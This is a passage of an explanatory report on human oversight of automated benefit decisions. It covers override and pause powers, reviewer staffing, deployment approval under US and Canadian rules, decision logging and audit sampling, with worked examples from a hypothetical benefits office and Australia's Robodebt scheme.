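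*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee went further in November and called for immediate legislation. According to Aged Care Insite, the Senate had already passed the opposition's bill to restore the override, but the bill stalled after the government moved to shut down debate. A year after the launch, assessors still can't override the result for ongoing home support.

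### Stopping the whole system

Overriding a decision leaves the faulty rule in place, so someone must also be able to stop the rule from producing more cases. The EDPS recommends a formal "stop-the-line" power, which lets reviewers pause the entire system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. The phrase comes from factories where any worker can halt production.

At the Household Benefits Office, a caseworker who has cleared three similar claims from people on four-weekly pay could pause all suspensions. A named senior official would then have two working days to find out whether the flags share a fault and decide whether to resume. A mistaken pause would delay decisions on about 160 claims by two days. If there is a fault and it causes all 40 wrong flags a week, each week sooner that the office stops it would spare up to 40 people a wrong suspension, not counting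 those whose flags reviewers would have corrected anyway. The office can therefore accept several false alarms for each real one.

The pause should stop suspensions but not enquiries, so that caseworkers keep receiving the payslips they need to find the fault. Caseworkers also need to know about one another's cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from people who monitor overall results and can redesign the system. The office could connect the two groups with a short weekly meeting, attended by someone who can change the rule, where caseworkers compare their overrides.

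### A hundred hours a week

Reviewing 400 flags a week at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours. If a caseworker can spend 25 hours a week on reviews and needs the rest for telephone calls, letters, training and meetings, the office needs four caseworkers. Each reads 20 files a day, which takes five hours.

That calculation doesn't allow for absences. When one of the four caseworkers is on holiday, 100 claims go unread that week. If each caseworker is away for seven weeks a year through leave, illness and training, the office needs 4.6 caseworkers, so it should hire five.

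Suppose the office gets two caseworkers instead of four. In their combined 50 hours, they can either spend seven and a half minutes on each claim or review a random half of the claims at full length. Four caseworkers with a catch rate of 50 per cent would stop 20 of the week's 40 wrong flags. Two caseworkers reviewing half the claims would stop 10. Reviewing every claim at double speed would stop more than 10 only if their catch rate stayed above 25 per cent. It might, because a payslip takes little time to read. But a hurried caseworker will probably skip the call to the claimant, and in Michigan some wrong findings came to light only when the agency reached the person.

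The software records 400 confirmed or cleared flags whether each took fifteen minutes or two, so managers see the same figure either way. For this reason the EDPS recommends a maximum number of cases per shift, and that reviewers do no other work while reviewing. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, according to the EDPS, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. By contrast, if the office sets a maximum of 20 files a day and 30 arrive, ten must wait, and managers can see that they are short of staff.

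The EDPS checklist also recommends that more than one person independently oversee a decision with legal effects or a high impact, and gives the withdrawal of funds as an example. Suspensions would qualify. There are two ways to do it:

- In parallel review, two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. The office would need 200 hours a week. If each catches half the wrong flags independently, and either can stop a suspension, together they catch 75 per cent, or 30 of the 40.
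- In sequential review, a second person checks the first one's decision. It saves time only if the second person sees few cases. If the office rechecks every suspension and the first caseworker has cleared 20 flags, 380 remain, which take another 95 hours.

The 75 per cent figure is optimistic. Two caseworkers with the same training and the same file will tend to miss the same things, and if neither has heard of four-weekly pay, the second adds nothing. Letting either one stop a suspension also means that more real overpayments continue. The first reader spares 20 people in 100 hours of work, and even at 75 per cent, the second spares only ten more in the same time. A small office would struggle to justify this for every suspension, but it could reserve parallel review for large debts. It would also need a rule for disagreements, and the EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker.

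Planted test cases take much less staff time. Airport screening already uses them. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught the fake weapon. Each week, the office could mix in ten old claims with flags known to be wrong and ten with flags known to be right, which would take five hours. After ten weeks, it could estimate how often caseworkers catch wrong flags and how often they clear correct ones, each to within about ten percentage points.

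The tests matter most when the software makes few mistakes. Each caseworker now sees about ten wrong flags a week. If the office cut the weekly total from 40 to two, each would see one a fortnight, and their attention would fade. Planted cases would keep them attentive, although these test only for the kinds of error the office already knows about. The EDPS adds that planted cases must not affect real people, so the office must ensure that a test claim can't trigger a letter or stop anyone's payment.

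### When the time runs out

Sooner or later, day 15 will arrive before anyone has read the file. The office has to decide in advance what happens then, and its choice affects who bears the consequences of a staff shortage.

If the payment stops by default, the office can halve its review team without any visible consequence for itself. Two caseworkers who read each claim in full will leave 200 claims a week unread, and about 20 of those claimants will lose money they are entitled to. If the payment continues by default, the same shortage produces a backlog that managers will notice, because it grows by 200 claims a week. After ten weeks, 2,000 people are still receiving money that the software has questioned, and about 1,800 of them are overpaid.

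While a benefit file awaits review, continuing the payment is the better default, because an overpayment is easier to put right than a missed rent payment. But an unlimited delay also harms claimants, since those who are overpaid build up larger debts. A reasonable compromise is to continue the payment for four weeks and then pass the file to a supervisor, who must decide it. The software should never make that decision. The office should also count these files separately, because a reviewer who has not read a file has neither overridden the software nor agreed with it.

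The default while a case awaits review can differ by step. Registering a debt is not urgent enough to justify doing it before someone has read the case, so that step can wait. Where delay is dangerous, as with an application for emergency housing, the sensible default may be to grant help until someone has reviewed the application.

### When reviewers have to step in too often

In its self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS rejects launching a poor system and relying on caseworkers to correct it, which all these measures make tempting. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the agency should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

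The checklist doesn't define "frequent". At the Household Benefits Office, one flag in ten is wrong, and each wrongly flagged claimant loses money unless a caseworker steps in. That seems frequent by any ordinary meaning. The same error rate would be excellent if a flag only prompted a caseworker to look, because no claimant could be harmed unless the caseworker acted.

To satisfy the EDPS, the office could therefore either use the flag only as a prompt, so that no payment stops until a caseworker has found evidence against the claimant, or reduce the number of wrong flags. The second option often takes less work than it seems. If 30 of the 40 wrong flags came from four-weekly pay, a programmer could remove them by correcting one rule, whereas four caseworkers with a catch rate of 50 per cent would still miss 15 of them every week.

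## Approving a system before it is deployed

The Household Benefits Office can correct its rule on four-weekly pay before anyone loses money, but only if somebody finds the fault and has the power to delay the launch. The deployment gate exists to make both possible. The approver has to decide whether this office may use this system on these claimants, with the staff it has and with payments stopping at the point shown on the process map. A board that examines only the data, as HMRC's did, leaves the rest of the process unapproved.

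### What the approver needs to see

Approval should start with the legal basis, because good test results can't make an unlawful step lawful. For each consequential step, the file should cite the provision that permits it and record whether that provision requires a person's judgement.

The next step is to test the software on representative cases, where the overall accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose the supplier reports that the software handles 99.8 per cent of claims correctly. This could well be true, since the software checks 20,000 claims a week and wrongly flags 40. But one flag in ten is wrong, and only the people who are flagged stand to lose money. The office should therefore draw its test sample from flagged claims, because 1,000 claims picked at random would include only about 20 flags, two of them wrong.

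The sample also has to be large enough. If one flag in ten is wrong, a tester who checks 30 flags still has a 4 per cent chance of finding no errors. Finding no errors in 300 flags is much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about as low even if only one flag in a hundred is wrong. Checking 300 flags at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. In the office's case, the tester would find about 30 errors, and if four-weekly pay causes three-quarters of them, the tester would see the pattern by sorting the results by pay cycle.

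The pilot should use the same staff and steps as production. The caseworkers should be those the office will employ, reading 20 files a day while payslips arrive late and the telephone rings as usual. The pilot won't harm anyone if caseworkers only decide what they would do about each flag and no payment stops. The office should also give them 200 planted test claims, half of them wrongly flagged, so that after 50 hours' work the approver knows what share of the wrong flags they catch. In any one month, only about a twelfth of employers who pay every four weeks pay twice, so a short pilot will miss most of these cases. The office therefore also needs to run a full year of old records through the software.

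The impact assessment sets out who could be harmed, how badly, and how long the harm would take to put right, and then a named person has to sign. In the FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the attorney Arthur D. Sidney argues that agencies must decide before deployment who can suspend a system and who answers for its failures. That is sensible, and the easiest way to do it is to name both people in the approval.

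Suppose a programmer corrects the four-weekly rule, which leaves about ten wrong flags among 370. The approver could then allow the launch on these conditions:

- for the first eight weeks, the office acts on no more than 100 flags a week;
- no payment stops until a caseworker has read the file;
- the head of operations pauses suspensions if more than eight of a week's 100 flags prove wrong, about three times the expected number;
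- the approval expires after 12 months, by which time every employer has gone through a full year of paydays.

An expiry date on the approval helps because the system then stops unless somebody can still justify it, instead of running until somebody objects.

### Changes that send a system back

A lot can change within 12 months, so the approval also needs to state what would trigger re-approval before then. The numbers below would suit the Household Benefits Office, but another agency would have to set its own.

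| What changes | When the office must seek approval again |
| --- | --- |
| Model or rules | Any new threshold or matching rule; any new version that changes the result for more than 2 per cent of a fixed set of old claims, half of them flagged |
| Data | A new source, a longer period of records, or a supplier that changes how it records earnings |
| People affected | A new group of claimants, or a new use of the flag, such as starting fraud cases |
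| Staff | Reviewers with less experience or training than those in the pilot, or more than a third of the team replaced within three months |
| Volume | Fewer than 300 or more than 500 flags a week for two weeks running, or more than 20 files a day for each caseworker |
| Human check | Anyone moves it, removes it, changes what the reviewer sees, or changes what happens when nobody acts |
| Routing rule | Any change to which cases reach a person |
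| Letters | New demands for evidence, or a shorter time to reply |
| Law | Any amendment to the provisions behind a consequential step |

The volume limits need to allow for chance variation. If the office normally gets 400 flags a week, chance will often move the total by 20 and occasionally by 40 or 50, but hardly ever by 100. A fall matters as much as a rise, because it may mean that a data feed has failed.

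Not every trigger needs the full procedure. If the office hires new caseworkers, the approver needs a new catch rate but has no reason to re-examine the matching rule. The person who makes a change shouldn't decide whether it is too small to count. Staff should also be free to pause the system or narrow its use without asking anyone, or the approval requirement will delay repairs.

### The American memorandum and its exits

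Two national governments have put versions of this approval step into their own rules. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), reserves the strictest duties for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

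Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for such systems:

- test the system before deployment, with plans that reflect the results they expect in the real world;
- complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
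- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

The impact assessment contains most of what an approver needs, including the expected benefit over the existing process, whether the data is suitable, the likely effects on rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and their comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. This is a good arrangement, but the memorandum calls for that official to be at the "lowest appropriate level". It also encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results the AI is supposed to deliver, who would understand the work but also have the most to gain from a launch.

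The memorandum does not always require all seven practices. Like the EU's AI Act, it leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, such as the Household Benefits Office's comparison of earnings. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers, or state that it has none.

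Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The memorandum required them to keep the documents and be ready to report to OMB, but not to publish proof that they had complied. Anyone who wants to check a particular agency has to compare its annual public inventory of AI uses with its published waivers and its compliance plan. A high-impact system that is still running without a waiver should have a signed impact assessment, which is the useful document to request.

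### Canada's four levels

Unlike the American memorandum, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would cover the Household Benefits Office's system. But it does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, because of the law that founded that agency.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how a department will reduce it. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. The score determines the safeguards. In the table, the score ranges are current, but the other columns follow the directive as it stood before its latest amendment.

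| Level | Share of maximum risk score | Peer review | Final decision in each case | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Up to 25% | None | Software may decide | No separate approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide | No separate approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

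Reviewers can come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or contractors. The version published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the department to publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. Outsiders can therefore see the experts' views while there is still time to object, which the American memorandum does not provide for.

The score is the weaker part. A system with 90 of the maximum 169 points scores 53 per cent, which puts it at level III. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The system then has 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and falls to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. A department can therefore avoid the strongest safeguard, a final decision by a person, by promising enough of the others.

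The instructions also say that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows. An approver should ask which answers were guesses and what the level would be if each guess were wrong.

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing and monitoring. The government's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels, that peer reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system, and that departments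 record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. The final text does not follow the draft exactly, so the precise duties are those in the current directive.

Canada treats pilots more strictly than the United States does. If a pilot's output contributes to decisions about real clients, the system counts as in production and the directive applies. Canada's guidance on later changes is less complete. The government's guide to the directive's scope lists changes that require the system to be checked again, such as more advanced analysis, a different group of clients or use in another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and retraining with no significant effect on how the system functions do not require this. The list is open-ended, so a department could add a change of reviewers or moving a check to a later step. But all the examples concern the system and its use, so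 they would not prompt a department to consider its staff.

### Green's case against trusting the reviewer

Both governments treat human oversight as a safeguard. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policy documents. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern controversial risk assessments used in American criminal justice and Allegheny County's child welfare service. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result.

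Most of the research suggests that people can't reliably correct the software's mistakes. Green argues that promising human review therefore does harm of its own, because it makes a doubtful system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, had misgivings about the accuracy and fairness of risk scores in sentencing, but allowed them as long as judges kept their discretion. Green responds that if the court would not have accepted the scores without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for accepting them with that oversight.

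The reviewer also becomes a convenient person to blame. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind it blamed the officers who had used it, and so did the police chief, who called their investigation sloppy. The officers were careless, but they had not chosen the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green proposes instead that an agency publish a justification and then get public approval before it adopts a system. The agency would have to show that the system's purpose is acceptable, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that evidence supports any human role it proposes. The algorithm should have a smaller role the more discretion the decision requires and the less trustworthy the algorithm is relative to the stakes. Software could decide mostly on its own where little discretion is needed and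 the software has passed rigorous, transparent tests.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's argument suggests, as the call workers in Allegheny County showed. But the proposal still makes sense if some reviewers catch most errors and others almost none, because an agency can't tell which kind it has without a test. The Household Benefits Office's 50-hour test is the kind of evidence Green wants.

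Finding people to do the approving is a harder problem. They need the skill to read a test report and enough independence to reject it. A committee with neither will sign whatever the agency submits, much as a hurried caseworker confirms whatever the software proposes. Green's requirement would apply only to uses above some threshold of stakes, which reduces the number of systems to approve. The systems that matter most are also large enough to justify the effort. Two specialists who spend eight weeks on the Household Benefits Office's system use about 600 hours, as much as its caseworkers use in six weeks. The same effort would be hard to justify for a system that handles 20 cases a month.

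Approval also takes time, and the harm done by the delay depends on what the new system replaces. At the Household Benefits Office, an eight-week delay would hold back almost 2,900 correct flags. The office could raise most of them after launch because the records would still exist, but the claimants' debts would have grown by then. If the approvers used those weeks to find the four-weekly fault, they would prevent 30 wrong flags a week for as long as the system ran. If the old process is worse than the new one, each week spent on approval prolongs the old errors, so the approver should compare the two instead of judging the new system on its own.

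Public approval works poorly when conditions keep changing. A community cannot hold a review every time an office hires caseworkers, but if it approves a system only once, the approval will soon apply to a process that no longer exists. One solution is for the public body to approve limits, such as the highest acceptable error rate and the steps that cannot proceed without a person. A named official could then approve changes within those limits but would need the public body's approval to exceed them.

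Green's approach works best for stopping a bad system before it is deployed. The office still needs a caseworker to handle scattered errors like the cleaner's, but the approval process can at least establish whether that caseworker does the job well.

### The same accuracy, but different cases for review

Even if the caseworkers are good, the approver has to know which cases will reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026) shows that an accuracy figure gives little information about this. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. The study compared eight configurations of the model that differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the instructions included worked examples or asked the model to reason before it answered. Yorke checked the answers against labels that human coders had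 already assigned.

The eight configurations were almost equally accurate, scoring between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet for about a quarter of the questions, the topic assigned depended on the configuration. An approver who looked only at accuracy would have considered the configurations interchangeable.

Yorke then applied a rule that sends uncertain answers to a person, a kind of rule that British guidance describes. It flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99, which was between 0.9 and 41 per cent of the answers, depending on the configuration. From the published percentages, we can also estimate roughly how many wrong answers a reviewer would have seen in two of the configurations.

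| | Standard configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Answers sent for review | 36.0%, or about 430 | 0.9%, or about 11 |
| Wrong answers in total | About 365 | About 380 |
| Wrong answers sent for review | About 240 | About 6 |

With the standard configuration, a perfect reviewer could have corrected about two-thirds of the errors. With step-by-step reasoning, the same reviewer under the same rule could have corrected fewer than 2 per cent, because the other errors would never have reached the reviewer. If an agency switched from the standard configuration to step-by-step reasoning after approval, it would lose almost all of its human oversight with little change in accuracy.

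Part of this is an artefact of how the study measured confidence. It took the score from one position in the model's output, and when the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. This is hardly reassuring for an approver, since an agency could easily build the same flaw into its own routing rule, and the accuracy figure wouldn't reveal it. The study also tested only one model on one task, without real reviewers, and it counted an answer as wrong whenever it differed from the human coders' label.

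A supplier can improve a system's test score by leaving out "ambiguous" cases. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although none of its answers had changed. An average can also hide poor results on one subject. Average accuracy was about 70 per cent, but 92 per cent of the labels for questions about public lands were wrong.

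Yorke also read 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but mostly leave organisations to choose the measures and the pass mark. One British framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80 per cent acceptable outputs, which the Household Benefits Office would meet with one flag in ten wrong. Yorke proposes a short record of the exact version and configuration tested, the cases left out, the review rule, the person responsible and anything not tested. No one has yet shown that such a record improves decisions. However, it would take little time to write and would show an approver when a change of configuration had altered who gets reviewed.

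### How to tell that a gate is failing

Approval before deployment can fail even when all the paperwork is in order. Anyone who compares the approval file with what the agency does can usually see the signs.

| Failure | Sign |
| --- | --- |
| The approver examined a different process from the one now running | The pilot's staff, settings or order of steps differ from the current process map |
| The tests missed a group | The file gives one average, with no breakdown and no list of excluded cases |
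| The file counts a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence | It names the reviewer's role but gives no catch rate |
| The launch was settled in advance | The agency announced the date or booked the savings before the approver decided |
| The approval is out of date | The software team has logged many changes, and nobody has sought re-approval |
| The system went around the gate | A "pilot" has no end date, or the agency renews the same waiver every year |
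| Nobody owns the decision | Staff name a committee when asked who can stop the system |

An approval process that has never refused a system may also be failing, but this sign is less clear. Project teams may have learned what the approvers look for and fixed the faults beforehand, in which case the process is working well. The agency can find out by testing the approvers as it tests its caseworkers. It could resubmit the file for an old system with a known defect, such as the four-weekly rule before its correction, as if the system were new, and see whether anyone asks how the software treats people who are paid every four weeks.

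## Recording decisions and auditing the logs

Approvers can test a system only for faults that exist before launch. After launch, a payroll supplier may change how it records earnings, or caseworkers may stop opening payslips. To find these later faults, someone has to read a sample of finished decisions and work out which were wrong, which is possible only if the office recorded enough about each decision at the time.

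### What the record of one decision must hold

Suppose a log reviewer at the Household Benefits Office draws the cleaner's case three months after her payment stopped. The software's log for that Sunday night has four lines: the identity numbers matched, the payroll record exceeded her declared earnings, the difference was above the threshold, and the program set the flag. All four lines are accurate. The reviewer can confirm from them that the program ran as designed, but cannot tell that the wages belonged to another woman.

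To judge the decision, the reviewer needs a much wider record.

| What to record | In the cleaner's case | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs as they stood | Her declaration and the payroll record, with the employer's name, as of Sunday night | Nobody can reconstruct why the software flagged her |
| Versions of the rules, settings and any model | The rule that accepts an identity number without comparing names | The office can't find others affected by the same rule |
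| Output | The flag, and the amount she supposedly left out | The reviewer can't tell the software's proposal from the final decision |
| What the caseworker saw and did | Whether her payslips were on the screen, the decision, and the document that settled it | An honest mistake looks the same as an unread file |
| Time taken | When the caseworker opened and closed the file | Nobody notices that 20 files took 20 minutes |
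| Notices | Which letter went out, when, and to what address | A missing reply looks like an admission |
| What followed | The suspension, the debt, any appeal and its result, and the date of repayment | The office never learns that it was wrong |

The first row is easy to get wrong because many databases keep only the current value. If the employer corrects the mistyped digit in the second month, the other woman's wages disappear from the cleaner's file, and the reviewer finds a suspension with no apparent cause. The office therefore must save a copy of the data it used.

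Version numbers also help the office correct past mistakes. Once it finds a fault in a rule, it can list everyone whose claim was processed under that version, including people who never complained. Version numbers on letters are useful for the same reason. HMRC could not say how many people had received its 14-page form, so it would have struggled to contact them about it.

A short review time in the logs can be adequate, since a caseworker can settle some claims from one payslip in two minutes. Review times are most useful for choosing which files to look at. If managers use them to judge staff, some caseworkers will simply leave files open longer.

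Whatever minimum period the law sets for keeping logs, the office should keep these records for as long as it can still pursue a debt based on them. (AI agents that write out their reasoning produce a further kind of record, which the next section covers.)

### Why a system log is not enough

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what an agency should record across the whole life of a system. Its approach comes from English administrative law. A judge who reviews an official's decision mostly asks whether the official reached it properly, rather than whether the result was right. Reaching it properly includes considering all the relevant facts, ignoring irrelevant ones, and not leaving the decision entirely to someone else. A judge can check this without knowing how the official's mind works, and an auditor can often check an automated decision in the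 same way without knowing how the model works internally.

The paper's framework divides the process into four stages. The paper is mainly about machine learning, but the framework also suits simpler systems like the Household Benefits Office's.

| Stage | Steps | Examples for the Household Benefits Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Define the problem, assess the impact, buy the system | Why the office wanted the system, and whether the contract lets it inspect the supplier's records |
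| Model building | Collect and prepare data, train, test | Who assumed one wage payment a month, and which claimants the test data left out |
| Decision-making | Deploy, use, follow the consequences | The record of each decision, and the staff guidance in force that day |
| Investigation | Audit, disclose | What the auditors sampled and found, what the office did about it, and who opened the files |

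A system log covers only part of the third stage, and faults often begin elsewhere. In the case of four-weekly pay, the software applies its rule correctly every time. The mistake is an assumption that somebody made during design, and a reviewer needs the design records to discover that it was an assumption.

Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people in charge don't think to record the human parts of a process. They warn that an incomplete record can lead auditors to blame the wrong culprit. Suppose the office logs every click by its caseworkers but not the date on which payslips arrive. If the post room holds letters for a week, the log will make the caseworkers look slow. They also insist that agencies record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual.

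This could easily lead an agency to record everything, which the paper advises against. Reviewers can't find what matters in an enormous archive, and a file full of payslips and medical letters could do serious harm if it leaked. The paper's test is whether information is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will need an account of the decision. For the cleaner, that probably means keeping the payslips that settled the question and discarding a bank statement that nobody used.

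The paper does not specify which records to keep or test whether agencies that follow its framework make fewer mistakes. But it covers faults that would not have appeared in a log of what the software did, such as HMRC's relocated PAYE check and the Australian officers' outdated guidance.

### How many cases to read

The formula behind the approver's test of 300 flags also applies to log review. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every error has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in 299 random cases. A reviewer who recognises only half of the errors would need to read 598 cases for the same chance.

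A single error is little evidence of how common errors are. To track the error rate, the Household Benefits Office needs to sample cases regularly. Suppose it relies on log review alone, so that all 400 flags each week lead to suspensions, 40 of them wrong. Each week, reviewers read 50 of these cases at random, which takes 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. They should find about five errors. The count will vary by chance, but it will fall between two and eight in about nine weeks out of ten.

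The office can then choose a number that triggers an alarm. *Human review*, an audit checklist from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable error rate in advance. This makes it harder to explain a bad result away afterwards. If the office sets its alarm at 11 errors, it can expect the following:

| Share of suspensions that are wrong | Wrong suspensions a week | Errors expected among 50 cases | Chance of an alarm that week |
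| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (normal) | 40 | 5 | About 0.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 10 | About 40% |
| 40% | 160 | 20 | Over 99% |

At the normal rate, a false alarm would occur about once every three and a half years. Reviewers can detect a fourfold rise from the sample almost at once. Detecting a doubling takes between two and three weeks on average, though reviewers can do so with more confidence if they add up several weeks' results.

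Random samples can easily miss errors that affect small groups. If 2 per cent of the claimants suspended each week are foster carers, that is eight people, and a sample of 50 will include one of them on average and none in about one week in three. The software could be wrong about every foster carer for months while the overall error rate barely changed. The office should sample this group separately, and reviewers can read all eight cases in two hours.

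It must then weight the results by each group's share of the caseload. If four of the eight foster carers' cases are wrong, and five of 50 cases drawn from everyone else, adding them together gives nine errors in 58 cases, or 16 per cent. That overstates the problem because foster carers make up far more of the sample than of the caseload. They are only 2 per cent of the caseload, so the correct estimate is 2 per cent of their 50 per cent error rate plus 98 per cent of everyone else's 10 per cent rate, or just under 11 per cent.

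The office can sample a group separately only if it has thought of that group. Software can help find others by counting all 400 suspensions by pay cycle, region, employer and type of reply. These counts don't show which decisions are wrong, but reviewers can use a sudden cluster to choose which cases to read next.

### How long the fault keeps running

The detection delay includes the time before anyone reads a case, the time it takes to recognise the fault, and the time before someone with the power to stop it does so. An agency can shorten the first without reading more cases.

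Suppose the error rate jumps to 40 per cent. If reviewers read 50 cases the following week and the office fixes the fault by that Friday, it will have run for two weeks and caused 320 wrong suspensions. If they save up the same work and read 650 cases at the end of the quarter, the fault will have run for at least 13 weeks and caused at least 2,080 wrong suspensions. The quarterly sample gives a more precise estimate of the error rate, but the extra precision doesn't help the office if the estimate comes three months late.

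Rare faults take longer to find. A new fault that affects 1 per cent of suspensions harms four people a week. Reviewers who check 50 cases a week need about six weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one example, and 24 people will have lost money by then. The reviewers may also mistake the first example for a scattered error.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Using appeals in place of an audit may cost less, because claimants find the errors themselves, but appeals are a biased sample, like the requests to review Australia's aged-care assessments. Suppose that in one week eight of the 40 wrongly suspended people appeal and win, and eight of the 360 correctly suspended people appeal and lose. Half of all appeals succeed, although only a tenth of the decisions were wrong. The other 32 wrongly suspended people don't appear in the appeal figures.

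The trend in appeals can also mislead. If the office replaces a clear letter with a confusing one, fewer people will appeal, and a manager who watches only appeals will think the decisions have improved. Complaints have the same weakness, and they tend to come from people who have time, confidence and someone to help them.

Appeals are good evidence of what kind of mistake an office is making. When a tribunal explains why one decision was wrong, the same error may have affected thousands of others. After each successful appeal, the office should therefore search its log for other decisions with the same error.

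### Two American audits by random sample

The United States has audited unemployment benefits by random sample for decades. Under Benefit Accuracy Measurement, each state draws a few payments every week, and investigators reinvestigate each claim by contacting the claimant and employers instead of relying on the file. Most states examine about 480 payments a year and take separate samples of refused claims. If one payment in ten is wrong, 480 cases are enough to estimate the year's error rate to within about three percentage points. But with only about nine cases a week, a jump in the error rate to 40 per cent would raise the number of errors found each week from about one to about four, and a state that waited for the annual figure could miss the change for months.

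SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, has a similar audit called quality control. State reviewers recheck a random sample of households each month, around a thousand a year in a large state, and federal reviewers recheck part of that sample. This second check matters because the federal government penalises states with persistently high error rates, which gives state reviewers a reason to find fewer errors. The Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not trust the states' data. The headline rate also adds overpayments and underpayments together, so it does not show how many households received too little.

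A sample of current payments also leaves out debts that an agency raises against people who stopped claiming years ago. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised many such debts. An auditor who wants to cover them has to sample them directly.

### How Robodebt replaced staff enquiry

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government debt programme that ran from 2015 to late 2019. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, already compared people's declared incomes with tax records. Each year its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. They looked for an explanation, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They might then raise a debt.

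Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview, describes the scheme that replaced this. DHS had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. At the old pace, staff would have needed more than 40 years to examine them all. Under the new scheme, DHS told people to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the annual figure, the software divided the income evenly across the period the employer had reported, often the whole year. The software then counted an overpayment wherever the resulting fortnightly amount exceeded the limit.

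The law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging income repeated Michigan's mistake, but over up to a year instead of a quarter. A student who earned A$13,000 in ten fortnights of summer work would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of the other 16, when she studied and claimed benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which presents findings from an expert report to the commission, notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

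DHS also shifted the burden of proof to individuals, who had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to push people online. Many former claimants had moved and never received a letter, so the software averaged their income by default and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

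The online system went into full operation in September 2016, and DHS was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

### The warnings

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) includes many warnings, some from before Robodebt's launch. The Department of Social Services (DSS), shown in the table, was responsible for policy and the law.

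| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | DHS finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from those calculated by hand | The proposal goes ahead |
| Late 2014 | A DSS lawyer advises that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that reaches Cabinet no longer mentions averaging |
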